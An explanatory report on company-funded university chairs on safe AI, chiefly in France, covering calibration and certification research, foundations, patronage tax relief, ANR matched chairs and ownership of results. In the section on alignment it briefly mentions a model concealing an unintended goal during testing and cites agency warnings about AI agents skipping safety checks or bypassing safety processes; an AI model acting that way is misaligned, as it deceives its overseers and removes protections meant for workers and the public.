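# University chairs on safe AI paid for by industry: funding, governance and independence

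## What an industrial chair on safe AI is

An industrial chair is a university research and teaching programme led by one named academic and funded wholly or partly by companies, usually for three to five years. French universities and engineering schools run many of them. Fondation INSA Lyon's *Programme de chaires de recherche & d'enseignement* lists chairs on tyres with Michelin, on aircraft transmissions with Safran and on road freight with Volvo. Several chairs created since 2022 study artificial intelligence, in particular how to make it dependable enough for a production line, a power grid, an aircraft or a bank.

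### Chair, holder, sponsor, foundation

English-speaking universities mostly use "chair" to mean a professor's post. Under the University of Toronto's *Policy on Endowed and Limited Term Chairs, Professorships, Distinguished Scholars* (2010), the holder receives a full-time academic appointment, normally as a tenured full professor, and keeps the chair for five years, renewable once. A French chair is closer to a project with a budget. Université Paris-Saclay defines it as a set of research, teaching and outreach activities around one theme, with funding from outside partners that must be both significant and disinterested. At Aix-Marseille University, the university and the sponsors define the research areas together beforehand, which is slightly at odds with the idea of disinterested funding. ANITI, the AI research cluster in Toulouse, held a morning of meetings between prospective chair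 holders and industrial partners eight weeks before applications closed.

The chair holder is the academic who leads the programme and deals with the company. Some chairs pay the holder's salary, according to Sorbonne Université's *How to establish a Company Chair*. Other holders already have a public post. Sébastien Destercke, who holds the chair on safe AI at Compiègne, north of Paris, is a researcher at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Either way, the chair depends heavily on its holder. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Physical and Artificial Intelligence systems*, Bachoc describes his own chair in Toulouse, which was worth €350,000 and paid for by the cluster. It ended in its first form in 2025, earlier than planned, because he moved to the University of Lille. A larger chair with several leaders took over the work.

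A sponsor is any company or foundation that pays for a chair. A chair may have one sponsor or several. Mines Paris – PSL's *Industrial chairs* lists one chair with Safran as its only industrial partner and another with ten partners. A university foundation, which collects gifts for the university, usually acts as an intermediary between the sponsors and the laboratory. According to Université de Bordeaux's *Devenir mécène*, the foundation raises the money, administers it, and handles events and publicity. Compiègne has a partnership foundation, a French type of foundation with its own legal personality that a public university creates with companies or other founders. Most of these arrangements also include a steering committee. CY Fondation's *Les chaires partenariales* (2014) describes one in which the chair's head meets representatives of the university, the foundation and the sponsor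 once or twice a year to set the chair's direction and choose which projects to fund.

A company can fund a university in three basic ways. It can make a gift, called patronage (*mécénat*) in France, which supports a cause of general interest and brings the company no significant direct return. It can sign a research contract, under which it pays for defined work and negotiates rights over the results. Or it can provide an endowment, which is capital that the university invests so that the yearly income can pay for a chair permanently.

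In practice, chairs combine gifts with research contracts. Fondation INSA Lyon budgets a typical chair at €1 million over five years. The company provides this money as a gift and gets one dedicated professor and two or three doctoral or postdoctoral projects on a broad theme. The same framework agreement can also include research contracts on narrower, more applied questions, with terms on industrial property. A company can therefore be a donor for the general theme and a customer for the applied part, and someone who knows only that a laboratory has a chair with that company cannot tell whether the gift or a contract paid for a given result.

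### What a manufacturer means by safe

Destercke explains the idea by comparing AI to an aeroplane, which passengers board without understanding how it works because they know that the risk of a serious accident is very low. In *Heading for safe and robust AI*, from the technology university at Compiègne (UTC), he names two properties that an AI system needs before a manufacturer can trust it in the same way.

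He calls one of them safety, in the narrow sense that a system's stated confidence should match how often it is right. Statisticians call this calibration, and write it as P(correct | stated confidence *p*) = *p*. Suppose a camera on a production line passes 1,000 castings as sound, each with 90% confidence. If the system is calibrated, about 900 of them will be sound. If only 700 are, the plant has let through three times as many bad castings as its manager planned for.

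A guarantee asks for more than good calibration on past data. UTC's *An academic Chair of Safe Artificial Intelligence* gives predictions with a guaranteed error rate as an aim, as a step towards certification, and conformal prediction is among the methods on its list. The procedure is simple enough to follow by hand:

1. An engineer sets aside 1,000 examples with known answers that the model did not see in training, and gives each a score for how badly the model's output fits the right answer.
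2. For an error rate of 5%, she sorts the scores and takes the 951st smallest as a threshold.
3. For each new casting, the system returns every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. Often that is just "sound"; for a doubtful casting it may be "sound or cracked".

If the new castings come from the same source as the 1,000 examples, the set of answers will contain the right one at least 95% of the time, however good or bad the underlying model is. (A bad model gives long, unhelpful sets.)

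Two difficulties remain, and much of the research addresses them. The first is that the 95% is an average. A system that errs on 2% of common parts and on 32% of a rare part that makes up a tenth of production has an overall error rate of 5%. UTC therefore wants guarantees for each individual case. The second is that the guarantee covers only data "from the same source". It lapses if the lighting changes, a new supplier delivers different steel, or a fault appears that was not in the training data. This is why the second property on Destercke's list is robustness, the ability to adapt to changed conditions without losing quality.

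In aviation, a low error rate is of little use until the certification authority accepts the evidence for it. Claire Pagetti of ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, leads a Toulouse chair on this problem, CertifEmbAI, with two Airbus engineers. According to ANITI, the team develops small neural networks and tries to prove mathematically that they meet the safety requirements, which is a stronger result than passing any number of tests. It then translates each network into code for the aircraft's hardware without changing what the trained network computes. In operation, a separate monitor checks for perception errors and keeps the system within the conditions it was designed for. Such proofs have succeeded on small networks, and the chair is now attempting them for harder tasks such as recognising objects in camera images. Several of its members also sit in the working group that drafts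 the aviation guideline on machine learning, so they help write the rules that their own methods will have to satisfy.

### The other meaning of AI safety

Much public discussion of AI safety is instead about advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and whether they might pursue goals that nobody intended. Researchers call this field alignment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behaviours should match what its makers or operators intended. It adds that scientists still cannot say what coherent goals, if any, today's models have, and that most of the research therefore deals only with behaviour in practice.

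Some safety engineers object to calling alignment "safety". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment is a matter of meeting requirements, which doesn't prove that a system is safe, because a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt people. For example, a metal press that stamps at the specified speed meets its requirements, but it will crush a hand if there is no guard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to justify running a dangerous system. It argues that the safety cases now appearing for general-purpose models depart from much of the established method and are weaker as a result.

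*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) fairly objects that treating AI safety as just a branch of safety engineering excludes many projects that aim to prevent harm from AI, merely because they do not use engineering methods.

Whether a system's errors can be counted matters more here than the dispute over the word. A crack detector has one task, and each part it inspects has a right answer, so its owner can state an error rate. Nobody can list all the tasks and right answers for a model that both writes software and gives medical advice. Tests would also fail to detect an unintended goal if the model concealed it during testing.

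The two fields now overlap in factories, because companies have begun to deploy AI agents. These systems, usually built around a language model, plan a series of steps and carry them out themselves. The survey *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) lists unauthorised commands and skipped safety checks among the possible effects of vulnerable language models in a plant. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, warn operators of essential services about models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined the Australian agency and others in issuing guidance on adopting agents carefully in critical infrastructure (NSA, 2026).

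One of the newest French chairs, sponsored by the engineering and IT services company ALTEN at the engineering school CentraleSupélec, near Paris, studies groups of agents that run factories, energy networks or vehicle fleets together. The research plan covers language models that invent facts, errors that spread from one agent to the next, and ways to call in a human when confidence is low. It also covers how agents can cooperate without "undesirable emergent behaviours", a concern shared with alignment research. But none of the chair's three research themes concerns what goals a model has picked up in training. If an agent skips a safety check, the programme offers ways to detect and contain the failure, but leaves the question of why the model came to behave that way to alignment researchers.

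### Six chairs compared

The table covers five French chairs and one Canadian chair. Some starting dates depend on which event is counted. *Launch of the Chair on Trustworthy AI* (2022), from LaBRI, the computer science laboratory at Bordeaux, puts the start in September 2022. LaBRI's *Official Launch of the Trustworthy AI Chair* (2023) describes a formal launch nine months later, after several years of drafting a project, persuading the foundation's board and looking for sponsors. For the chair sponsored by the bank Crédit Agricole, École polytechnique's *Chaire Intelligence artificielle de confiance & responsable* gives 2023 as the year of creation, while its *Inauguration of the Chair “Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence”* (2024) reports the ceremony in March 2024. Dates for the ALTEN chair come from CentraleSupélec's *A new chair for trustworthy AI in critical industrial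 systems* (2026), and the Canadian entry comes from the University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*.

| University | Sponsor | Start | Term | Company money | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTC, Compiègne | Sopra Steria, through the UTC foundation | early 2022 | 5 years | not stated | reliable predictions, robust models |
| LaBRI, Bordeaux | Talan, Guy Hoquet, Floa Banque, FieldBox.AI, Athome Solutions | September 2022 | 5 years planned | not stated | trust in AI decisions, technical and human |
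| École Polytechnique | Crédit Agricole | 2023, inaugurated March 2024 | not stated | not stated | reliable, explainable and energy-saving AI |
| ANITI, Toulouse (CertifEmbAI) | Airbus as main industrial partner | 2024 | 4 years | not stated | AI that can pass aviation certification |
| CentraleSupélec | ALTEN | announced March 2026 | 3 years at first | not stated | groups of AI agents in critical industries |
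| University of Toronto | Google | not stated; no holder named | permanent (endowed) | C$10 million | AI in general, not safety in particular |

Only Toronto states how much a chair costs. The French announcements list the sponsors and often the number of doctoral posts, but they don't include enough information to work out how much any one company gave.

### Why each side wants one

The sponsors have different uses for the results. Airbus and Crédit Agricole can apply them in their own aircraft and banking. Sopra Steria and ALTEN sell services to other companies, so a method from the chair may become part of what they sell. Yann Rougemont, ALTEN's innovation director, speaks of giving industrial clients reliable AI that complies with the European Union's AI Act from the start.

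Companies also want to recruit through chairs. Université Paris-Saclay tells prospective sponsors that a chair lets them spot talent and future employees. In *Join and co-create the "Trustworthy AI" Chair*, the business school KEDGE, a partner in the Bordeaux chair, says sponsors can also help shape training courses around their recruitment needs, strengthen their reputation as employers, get access to researchers and sit on the steering committee. Its brochure, *Lancement de la Chaire IA Digne de Confiance*, offers them an outsourced R&D space for five years, which is hard to reconcile with a disinterested gift. These brochures are sales material, so they are better evidence of what universities think companies want than of what any sponsor received.

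Industrial chairs attract academics because they fund posts and provide material that a laboratory cannot easily produce. Université Paris-Saclay recommends chairs to its scientists as a flexible way to hire doctoral students and engineers, buy equipment and gain academic visibility. The Bordeaux chair funded two doctorates at its launch. Paul-Henry Cournède, research director at CentraleSupélec, values the ALTEN chair because it lets his colleagues study fundamental questions with real industrial data and under real constraints. A team can simulate cracked castings and failing sensors, but moving from simulation to real surroundings is one of the problems on the Compiègne list, and companies hold many of the records needed to study it.

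## Gifts through a university foundation

Companies fund chairs at Université Paris-Saclay and École polytechnique through gifts made under a patronage agreement (*convention de mécénat*). The university keeps the results. The company gets much of the money back in lower taxes, but it qualifies for this relief only if it asks for very little in return.

### From the agreement to the laboratory

A company that wants to give money to a chair on reliable AI must first agree on a programme with the university. At École polytechnique, the school, its foundation and the patron draw up the programme together and share its governance. The school promises to respect academic freedom and to be transparent towards the patron.

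The company then pays the foundation, usually in regular instalments. It can also lend staff or give goods and services that it produces. For an AI chair, an experienced engineer's time may be worth more than the equivalent cash. For tax purposes, the company values these gifts at cost, and the recipient doesn't have to justify the figure. The cost of an employee on loan is salary plus social charges, up to a cap, according to BOFiP's *BIC* (2022), a chapter of the official tax bulletin.

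The foundation then passes the money to the laboratory. At CY Fondation, the steering committee can spend it on doctoral and postdoctoral grants, equipment, scientific events and student scholarships. The researchers may therefore receive the €150,000 only as a doctoral grant and a new server.

The company claims its tax relief by filing a form with its annual return. Since January 2022 it has also needed a receipt in an official format, in case the tax office asks for proof. The recipient of the gift issues this receipt. If a foundation has only collected the money on behalf of another eligible body, that body must issue it.

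### Why a foundation stands in between

A French university can accept gifts directly. In its *Guide des fondations universitaires* (2025), the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche advises universities that cannot define a precise purpose for a foundation to do this instead of creating one.

A foundation's main advantage is that it avoids some paperwork. When a donor attaches conditions to a gift to a public institution, the supervising minister normally has to authorise the institution's decision to accept it. Gifts to a university foundation are exempt, but the university's board has two months to object if the conditions are clearly excessive, for example if the donor demands too much in return. The exemption matters for chairs because a sponsor wants its money to go to one theme and one team, which makes the gift conditional. A university foundation also has its own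 budget and accounts, which keep chair money separate from the university's general funds.

Three types of foundation exist specifically for higher education and research. The table follows the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Tableau des caractéristiques des fondations universitaires, partenariales et de coopération scientifique*.

| | University foundation | Partnership foundation | Scientific cooperation foundation |
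|---|---|---|---|
| Own legal personality | no | yes | yes |
| Minimum capital | none | €150,000 | €1.5 million |
| Who authorises it | the university's own board | the rector, who heads the state's regional education authority | the research minister, by decree |

A university foundation is the easiest to create. It needs at least one private founder, because public bodies may provide no more than half of its starting capital. Legally it remains part of the university, which signs most agreements on its behalf. The university's board must approve any spending decision above €500,000, or above €1 million if it covers several years. A chair costing €1 million over five years, the amount Fondation INSA Lyon budgets, would fall just within the multi-year limit.

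If a sponsor adds its money to a university foundation's capital instead of giving it for current spending, the foundation can spend at most 20% of the capital each year. It can therefore spend all the capital over the usual five years of a chair, if the capital is entirely private and the foundation's statutes allow it.

A partnership foundation, like the one in Compiègne that handles Sopra Steria's gift, can sign contracts and hold property in its own name. A public university or research body can create one alone. The foundation's programme of activities must have a budget of at least €150,000, which the founders can pay over five years, according to the *Tableau comparatif des véhicules juridiques dédiés au mécénat* from Admical, the French association for corporate patronage.

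A scientific cooperation foundation needs €1.5 million, ten times as much, and normally brings together several institutions, so it would be an expensive way to set up a single chair. Paris-Saclay uses another type, a foundation of recognised public utility, which also needs €1.5 million and requires a decree issued after an opinion from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

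A company's gift qualifies for the same tax relief whichever type receives it.

### What a gift costs the company

The relief comes from article 238 bis of the French tax code. For most companies, three lines are enough to work it out:

- yearly ceiling = €20,000 or 0.5% × turnover, whichever is higher
- tax reduction = 60% × gifts made that year, counting gifts only up to the ceiling
- net cost = gifts − tax reduction

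Université Paris-Saclay gives prospective sponsors the example of a €150,000 gift. The company's tax falls by 60% of that amount, or €90,000, so the gift costs it €60,000.

This is a much better deal than an ordinary business expense. A company subtracts an expense from its profit before it calculates its tax, so at a tax rate of 25%, a €150,000 bill for research saves it €37,500 and costs it €112,500. It cannot subtract a gift from its taxable profit as well, but the gift still costs it only about half as much as the bill. (A research contract may qualify for a separate research tax credit, which would narrow the gap.)

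The university's example doesn't give the size of the company. A company needs a turnover of at least €30 million for the whole €150,000 to fit under the ceiling of 0.5% of turnover in one year. Only turnover that corresponds to profits taxable in France counts, so a multinational may have a lower ceiling than its size suggests. The ceiling applies to all of a company's gifts together, including those to museums and sports clubs.

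A smaller company doesn't necessarily lose the relief, because it can carry the excess forward for five years, as long as the total stays under the ceiling in each of those years. The table shows what happens to a €150,000 gift paid all at once, if turnover stays the same and the company makes no other gifts.

| Turnover | Yearly ceiling | When the company gets the relief | Total relief | Net cost |
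|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 million | €150,000 | in the same year | €90,000 | €60,000 |
| €10 million | €50,000 | over 3 years | €90,000 | €60,000 |
| €3 million | €20,000 | over 6 years | €72,000 | €78,000 |

The smallest company loses out because €30,000 of its gift is still unused when the five years run out. It could avoid this by paying €30,000 a year for five years. Each payment would exceed the annual ceiling by €10,000, but the company could use up all the excess by the eighth year. Instalments therefore save a small sponsor money and are easier on its cash flow.

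Companies get tax relief of 60% on the first €2 million of their gifts in a year and 40% on the rest, according to BOFiP's *BIC* (2021), the chapter of the tax bulletin that covers the calculation. Its example is a gift of €3 million from a company with a ceiling of €1.7 million. In the first year, the company gets 60% of €1.7 million, or €1.02 million. It carries forward the other €1.3 million, of which €300,000 keeps the 60% rate and €1 million the 40% rate. The amount carried forward is worth another €580,000 in relief. If the company can use all of it, the total relief is €1.6 million and the gift costs €1.4 million.

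The lower rate probably affects chairs more than their typical size suggests. If a bank or an aircraft manufacturer already gives €2 million a year to other causes, a further €150,000 for a chair reduces its tax by only €60,000, leaving a net cost of €90,000. Gifts to certain charities that help people in need, such as those that provide free meals, do not count towards the threshold.

Paris-Saclay's figures date from January 2021, but they are still correct for gifts below the threshold. Admical gave the same rates and ceiling in July 2026. *Loi de finances pour 2026* (2026), a summary by the Centre français des Fonds et Fondations, the association of French foundations, lists no change to either in the latest finance act. But the act made foundations more expensive to run by ending their exemption from the apprenticeship tax, which employers pay on wages.

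In October 2025 a parliamentary committee adopted an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that would have doubled the ceiling for companies that had already reached it, if they made the extra gifts under an agreement of at least three years. Most chairs would meet that condition. The foundations' association does not list the measure among the changes in the final act.

### What a patron may receive

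In principle, a patron gets nothing in return. According to the Centre français des Fonds et Fondations (2023), the tax authority tolerates return benefits as an exception if they are worth much less than the gift.

The benefits a company receives in return are usually limited to 25% of its gift. This limit appears in a ministry presentation to university presidents from June 2009, published by France Universités (2009). The presentation also allows a university to attach the company's name to the university's activities. A company that gives €150,000 could therefore receive goods worth up to €37,500. If it had a use for them, the gift would in effect cost it €22,500 after tax relief.

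However, the 25% is more a rule of thumb than a strict legal limit. BOFiP's chapter on return benefits gives no percentage. The test, for which it cites a 2020 ruling by the Conseil d'État, is whether there is a "marked disproportion" between the gift and what the patron receives.

The bulletin's examples are fairly generous to patrons. In one, an IT company builds a database of a museum's drawings, a contribution worth €80,000 a year for two years. In return it gets its name on the museum's publicity, 100 free invitations a year for its staff and four private evenings a year for about fifty clients. This still counts as patronage, but it would not if the company required the museum's research centre to use only the company's hardware. By the same logic, a cloud provider could give computing time to an AI chair, but the gift might no longer count as patronage if the provider insisted that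 the laboratory use no other provider.

Patrons of a chair usually get modest benefits. For its chair on innovation, Fondation Paris-Saclay Université (2023) offers a technical training workshop for staff at the company's offices, and prominent mention in the chair's publicity and at events.

I expect the limit to work well for workshops and invitations, which have a market price, but badly for the benefits that matter most in research.

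A seat on the steering committee, early access to results and first contact with promising doctoral students are hard to price, and none of the bulletin's seven examples is about paying for research. The valuation is also open to bias. According to Admical's *Obligations déclaratives des entreprises mécènes et des OSBL* (2026), the recipient sets the value of the benefits, which count in full even if the patron never uses them. So when a company lends an engineer, the company values the gift and the foundation values the benefits given in return, and both are better off if the gift is valued high and the benefits low.

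### Who owns the results

The same principle applies to intellectual property. A patron cannot receive ownership of a patent in return for a gift, because a useful patent could easily be worth more than the gift that paid for the research. In its 2009 presentation, the ministry states that a company that funds a chair through patronage does not own the research.

The donor can still use the results. The foundation can license any patents it holds to a donor, but it cannot give that donor priority or a better price. If a doctoral student working under a gift-funded chair invents a better way to detect when a camera system has become unreliable, and the foundation patents it, the donor and its closest competitor can both ask for a licence on the same terms.

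A company that wants a share of the rights needs a research contract. According to UVSQ, the university at Versailles, such a contract comes with the research tax credit instead of the tax relief for patronage.

The patronage rule benefits safety research because a sponsor cannot use its gift to keep a method from others. A method for measuring an AI system's error rate, for example, is more useful to the public if every manufacturer can adopt it. But the rule covers only results, so a patron that helps to write the programme, as at École polytechnique, can still steer the chair towards questions that matter to its own products. It may also be better able than its competitors to use the answers, because it has the right data and machines.

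### When a gift is really a purchase

A payment is not a gift if the company gets a real service in return, even if the parties call it a gift in their agreement. For example, a sponsor would be paying for a service if the chair tested its software and gave it a private report. The same might be true of KEDGE's "outsourced R&D space", if that meant work done to a company's order.

The company then loses the tax reduction, which is €90,000 on a payment of €150,000. It could normally deduct the payment as a business expense instead. At a tax rate of 25%, the net cost would be €112,500, nearly double the €60,000 it had planned for.

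Because the recipient has sold a service, it may also owe corporation tax, VAT and local business tax on that activity under the rules in BOFiP. According to the ministry's guide, commercial income of up to €78,596 a year is exempt, provided that non-profit work clearly predominates. A body that knowingly issues receipts for payments that do not qualify for the tax reduction also faces a fine at the same rate as the reduction. For a €150,000 payment at the 60% rate, the fine would be €90,000.

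Tax inspectors can compare the company's accounts with the university's, or check whether the recipient issued an invoice or a gift receipt. These checks will catch a payment that the company records as a gift and the university records as a sale. They are much less likely to catch a payment that both sides record as a gift when the company receives informal advice from the chair's researchers in return.

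### The state's share

When a company gives €150,000 at the 60% rate, it bears €60,000 of the cost and the state bears €90,000 in lost tax. For a chair of €1 million over five years, the company bears €400,000 and the state €600,000, if the company stays under its ceiling and the €2 million threshold. The announcement will name the company as the sponsor, although taxpayers have paid more.

The state has no vote on how the chair spends this money and no say in what it studies. No official has to judge whether the research is worth funding before the company claims its tax relief. In a university foundation, the rector attends board meetings as the government's commissioner, but only in an advisory role. According to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, the rector checks that decisions are lawful, fit the foundation's purpose and are consistent with good management.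 If they are not, the rector can ask the board to vote again, and the decision then needs a two-thirds majority.

This arrangement is defensible because Parliament decided in advance that research deserves support, and a company that pays 40% of the cost itself has a reason not to waste the money. But the company is protecting its own interest, so public money for safe AI will tend to go to the problems of companies that have large tax bills and a use for the results. A town council worried about an unreliable benefits system pays no corporation tax on its public services, so it has no comparable way to direct state money to its problem.

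It is hard to establish how much the state spends on university chairs in this way, because the national figures cover patronage of every kind and don't show how much went to universities or to research on AI. The amendment on multi-year agreements cites a survey by Admical that counted 170,000 corporate patrons in 2023, 1.8 times as many as in 2018. Another amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, from the left-wing party La France insoumise, cites a tenfold rise in the cost of the relief between 2004 and 2018, as reported by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office. The party wanted to cut the rate to 50% and end the relief on gifts above €1 million, arguing that large groups were receiving a windfall.

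Until the end of 2026, a company that gives more than €10,000 a year must tell the tax authority who received the money, when, and what the company got in return. A law of May 2026 abolishes this declaration from 2027. According to *Mécénat d'entreprise* (2026), by the business law firm CMS, companies will instead have to describe their gifts in their management report, a yearly document written mainly for shareholders. The tax authority objected that it would lose data it could use directly to check recipients and track the cost of the tax relief, but parliament passed the change anyway.

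The new rule could make some industrial chairs easier to study. The management report must name the recipients and give the value of any return benefits, as the tax declaration did, and it must also describe the projects and their expected effects. A reader with access to a large sponsor's report might learn what its chair is supposed to achieve. But many small companies do not have to write such a report, so their gifts will become harder to trace.

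## Public money that matches company money

In a matched chair, a public body decides whether the project deserves funding and, if so, adds money to the company's. When a company makes a gift to a chair instead, the state contributes through the tax system and no official reviews the research. France's main matching scheme is the Industrial Chairs programme, which the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the national research funding agency, started in 2011.

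### How an ANR chair works

A company and a public laboratory agree on a subject and on a researcher to lead the work. The company pays half of the eligible cost in cash to the institution that hosts the chair, and ANR pays the other half. The project lasts four years. Several companies can share the private half, but none receives ANR money.

ANR's *Appel à projets Chaires industrielles (CHIN) Edition 2025* (2024) set the agency's share at between €500,000 and €1.2 million. ANR lowered the minimum to €400,000 in 2026. ANR's *Plan d'action 2027* (2026) keeps that range but allows grants as small as €250,000 in the humanities and social sciences. From 2027, researchers can apply all year round, with two rounds of selection. A chair with a strong social dimension can also bring in a second laboratory, which might suit a project on how plant operators come to trust an AI system.

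The cash rule is stricter than the rules on patronage, since an engineer on loan counts as a gift for tax purposes but not towards the company's half of an ANR chair. Doctoral students are a partial exception. Under a national scheme called Cifre, a company employs a student who also works in a public laboratory, with support from the research ministry. Any money the company pays the host institution under the accompanying contract counts as cash.

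ANR also limits how chairs spend the money. Equipment may be at most 30% of the eligible cost, and permanent staff and overheads at most 25% of the total budget. In a chair worth €1.2 million, these limits leave plenty of money for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers.

To qualify, a company must carry out research and development in France. The chair holder must devote all of their research to the chair's theme and at least half of their research time to the chair. ResearchConnect's *ANR Industrial Chairs Programme Open for 2026* gives the same conditions for the 2026 call. ANR does not accept a change of holder during the project, so a move like Bachoc's from Toulouse to Lille could seriously disrupt an ANR chair.

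ANR also rejects proposals to renew a chair with the same subject, the same holder and no new partners. This stops a company from turning four years of matched money into a permanent subsidy, although the wording suggests that adding one new partner would be enough to avoid the rule.

### How ANR chooses

At least two outside experts review each proposal in writing, and three members of the evaluation committee also assess it. The committee includes both academics and people from companies. It interviews the proposed chair holder alongside representatives of the host institution and the sponsors, then ranks the proposals. A smaller group, with members from the research ministry and the government department for business, draws up the list of projects to fund, and ANR makes the final decision.

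In 2025 the evaluators gave up to five points for each of these criteria:

- scientific excellence or technological novelty, and contribution to teaching
- quality and feasibility of the project
- excellence of the chair holder
- quality of the partnership, including the company's active role
- overall impact, including competitiveness and public policy priorities

They could add up to five bonus points, for example if the main sponsor was a small or medium-sized company or had never won before. In its presentation of the 2026 programme, ANR instead lists six equally weighted criteria, with no bonus. Relevance to the call is now a separate criterion.

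Neither version gives a separate mark for public safety. Under the 2025 rules, a chair could earn points for its overall impact with a promise of either fewer accidents or higher exports. The rules also offered one bonus point for considering effects that were neither economic nor purely scientific.

Competition for the industrial chairs is also fairly weak. In 2025 ANR received 13 eligible proposals and selected eight, a success rate of 62%. The rate has been above 50% every year since 2021. In 2024, by comparison, ANR selected about a quarter of the applicants to its much larger programme for collaborative projects with companies. Reviewers can still reject poor proposals for chairs, but they cannot be very selective with so few candidates. Most of the selection happens earlier, when a researcher has to find a company willing to commit several hundred thousand euros.

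### Who owns and publishes the results

The host institution and the companies must sign a consortium agreement that covers intellectual property, publication, commercial use of the results, the division of work and the payment schedule. ANR does not dictate how they split the rights. The partners must send ANR a copy of the agreement within three months of the results of the call, and the agency pays nothing until it receives one.

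A sponsor can therefore negotiate a share of the patents, which a patron cannot have. The agreement also determines whether the sponsor's competitors can use a new method.

The 2025 call requires the partners to deposit the full text of their scientific papers in an open archive and to provide a research data management plan within six months of the start. The deposit rule does not oblige them to write any papers. The partners set the publication rules in their own agreement, and a company might ask for time to file a patent or remove confidential data. ANR advises applicants to have their university's technology transfer office check the project summary, in case publishing it prevents a later patent.

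In safety research, this matters most for unfavourable results. If the team published a paper showing that a sponsor's detector fails in low light, it would have to put the paper in the archive, but its freedom to publish depends on a contract that outsiders do not normally see.

### What the programme has paid for

ANR funded 72 industrial chairs between 2012 and 2024, at a total cost of €59.9 million, or about €832,000 each. Materials science accounts for 31% of them and computing for only 6%, or about four chairs.

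AI has become more common since then. ANR's *Chaires industrielles* (2025) lists eight selected projects, two of them with AI in their titles. One uses it to monitor marine life from traces of DNA, and the other studies AI and social robots in care services. A third, on monitoring helicopters, refers to "embedded intelligence". The list does not give sponsors or amounts, but ANR's total for the year was €5.1 million, an average of about €640,000 per chair.

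ANR's *Appel à projets Chaires industrielles Édition 2026* (2026) lists 11 selected projects and two in reserve. A longer version of the list, ANR's *Appel à projets Chaires industrielles*, adds the companies and the amounts requested. These amounts are provisional because ANR still has to run administrative and financial checks, mainly on compliance with European state aid rules.

| Subject of the 2026 chair | Companies and industrial partners | Requested from ANR |
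|---|---|---|
| Mechanical properties of 3D-printed parts | Safran Additive Manufacturing, Framatome | €1,199,695 |
| Monitoring and modelling of metal processing | Safran, Framatome, ArcelorMittal, Aubert & Duval, Aperam | €1,050,000 |
| Reliable superconducting motors for aircraft | Safran | €1,000,000 |
| Seals for gas-insulated power grids | GE Vernova, CETIM | €999,084 |
| Vibration in aerospace structures | three Airbus divisions | €800,000 |
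| Industrial lasers for quantum technology | Toptica Photonics, Pasqal | €720,000 |
| Automated tool for nuclear fuel research | Orano | €688,159 |
| Peptides from the surroundings of tumours | Arthritis R&D | €567,500 |
| **AI:** very low-power neural networks | IMRA Europe | €432,911 |
| **AI:** physically grounded AI for collaborative robots | Schneider Electric | €431,000 |
| **AI:** agents for long-horizon operations in travel | Amadeus | €405,507 |

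The requests total €8.29 million. The three for AI chairs are the smallest on the list and account for €1.27 million, or 15%. All three are below the previous year's €500,000 minimum, so lowering the minimum may well have helped them.

Over the two years, five of the 19 selected chairs mention AI in their titles, or six if the helicopter project is counted. None mentions AI safety. Some may still involve safety, since a project on robots that work next to people will almost certainly have to consider injuries, and a probabilistic travel agent may need to detect when it is uncertain. Two of the 2026 titles mention reliability in the original French, but they concern aircraft motors and grid seals, not AI.

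French companies do pay for research on safe AI, but mostly outside ANR's Industrial Chairs programme. The chair at Compiègne gets its money through a foundation, and the Toulouse certification chair belongs to an AI cluster.

### Grenoble, Lille and Toulouse

Local schemes use the same basic idea but ask for company money at different stages.

MIAI, Grenoble's AI research cluster, required applicants for its industrial chairs to have already secured at least €300,000 in company cash (MIAI Cluster, *Appel à candidatures chaires industrielles*, 2025). Up to three companies could share the cost if each paid at least €100,000. Only permanent researchers could apply. The cluster then added an unspecified amount of its own money, and its executive committee decided on each application soon after receiving it.

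The current terms are much easier for a small sponsor. MIAI Cluster's *Appel à candidatures pour chaires industrielles* (2025), updated in May 2026, sets a minimum of €85,000 and stays open until the end of the year. Sponsorship and the salaries of postdoctoral researchers or engineers both count towards the minimum, and support from a university foundation can help an application. A company in Grenoble may therefore be able to combine the tax relief for a gift with a public top-up.

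The Métropole Européenne de Lille, the city's metropolitan authority, ties its chair funding to the local economy. Under its *Appel à projets « Chaires industrielles »* (2026), it pays 33% of a chair's full cost, up to €300,000 over three years. The total budget must be at least €900,000, and 33% of that is already €297,000, so the authority pays a smaller share of larger chairs. A university fund can add up to €100,000 for temporary staff.

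The full cost includes the salaries of permanent researchers, and the call sets no minimum for company cash, so a sponsor might pay considerably less than a third. For example, if a chair costs €900,000, the authority gives €297,000, the university fund adds €100,000 and existing staff account for €250,000, the company has to pay only €253,000.

In Lille, outside experts assess the proposals, and they are not allowed to work for competitors. A selection committee, which can include the region, the university and the local business clusters, then interviews the chair holder and the company and ranks the proposals. At least one sponsor must do research in the Lille area. The criteria cover benefits for the laboratory, the company and the local area, and Métropole Européenne de Lille pays special attention to whether the chair will help the company through ecological, digital or organisational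 change. That is a reasonable use of a local development budget, but it means proposals are judged partly on how well they meet the sponsor's needs.

In Toulouse, ANITI first asked an independent international jury to select chairs, then included them in its bid to ANR for national AI cluster funding. Among the winning projects, Bachoc's chair on uncertainty listed Airbus, Liebherr and Vitesco, and a project on languages with little training data listed Airbus and Liebherr. Others listed no company, including one on how intelligent machines change people's moral norms and another on reducing delays in courts.

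Neither of those subjects would be easy to fund under ANR's Industrial Chairs programme, because a company would have to pay half the cost. In Toulouse, a researcher could apply without money from a sponsor, although companies met prospective chair holders beforehand.

### What €600,000 buys

A manufacturer with €600,000 to spend over four years on research into reliable AI can give the money to a university foundation or use it as the private half of the funding for an ANR chair.

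The gift funds €600,000 of research but gives the company no rights over the results. If it falls within the limits for the 60% rate of tax relief, it costs the company €240,000 after tax.

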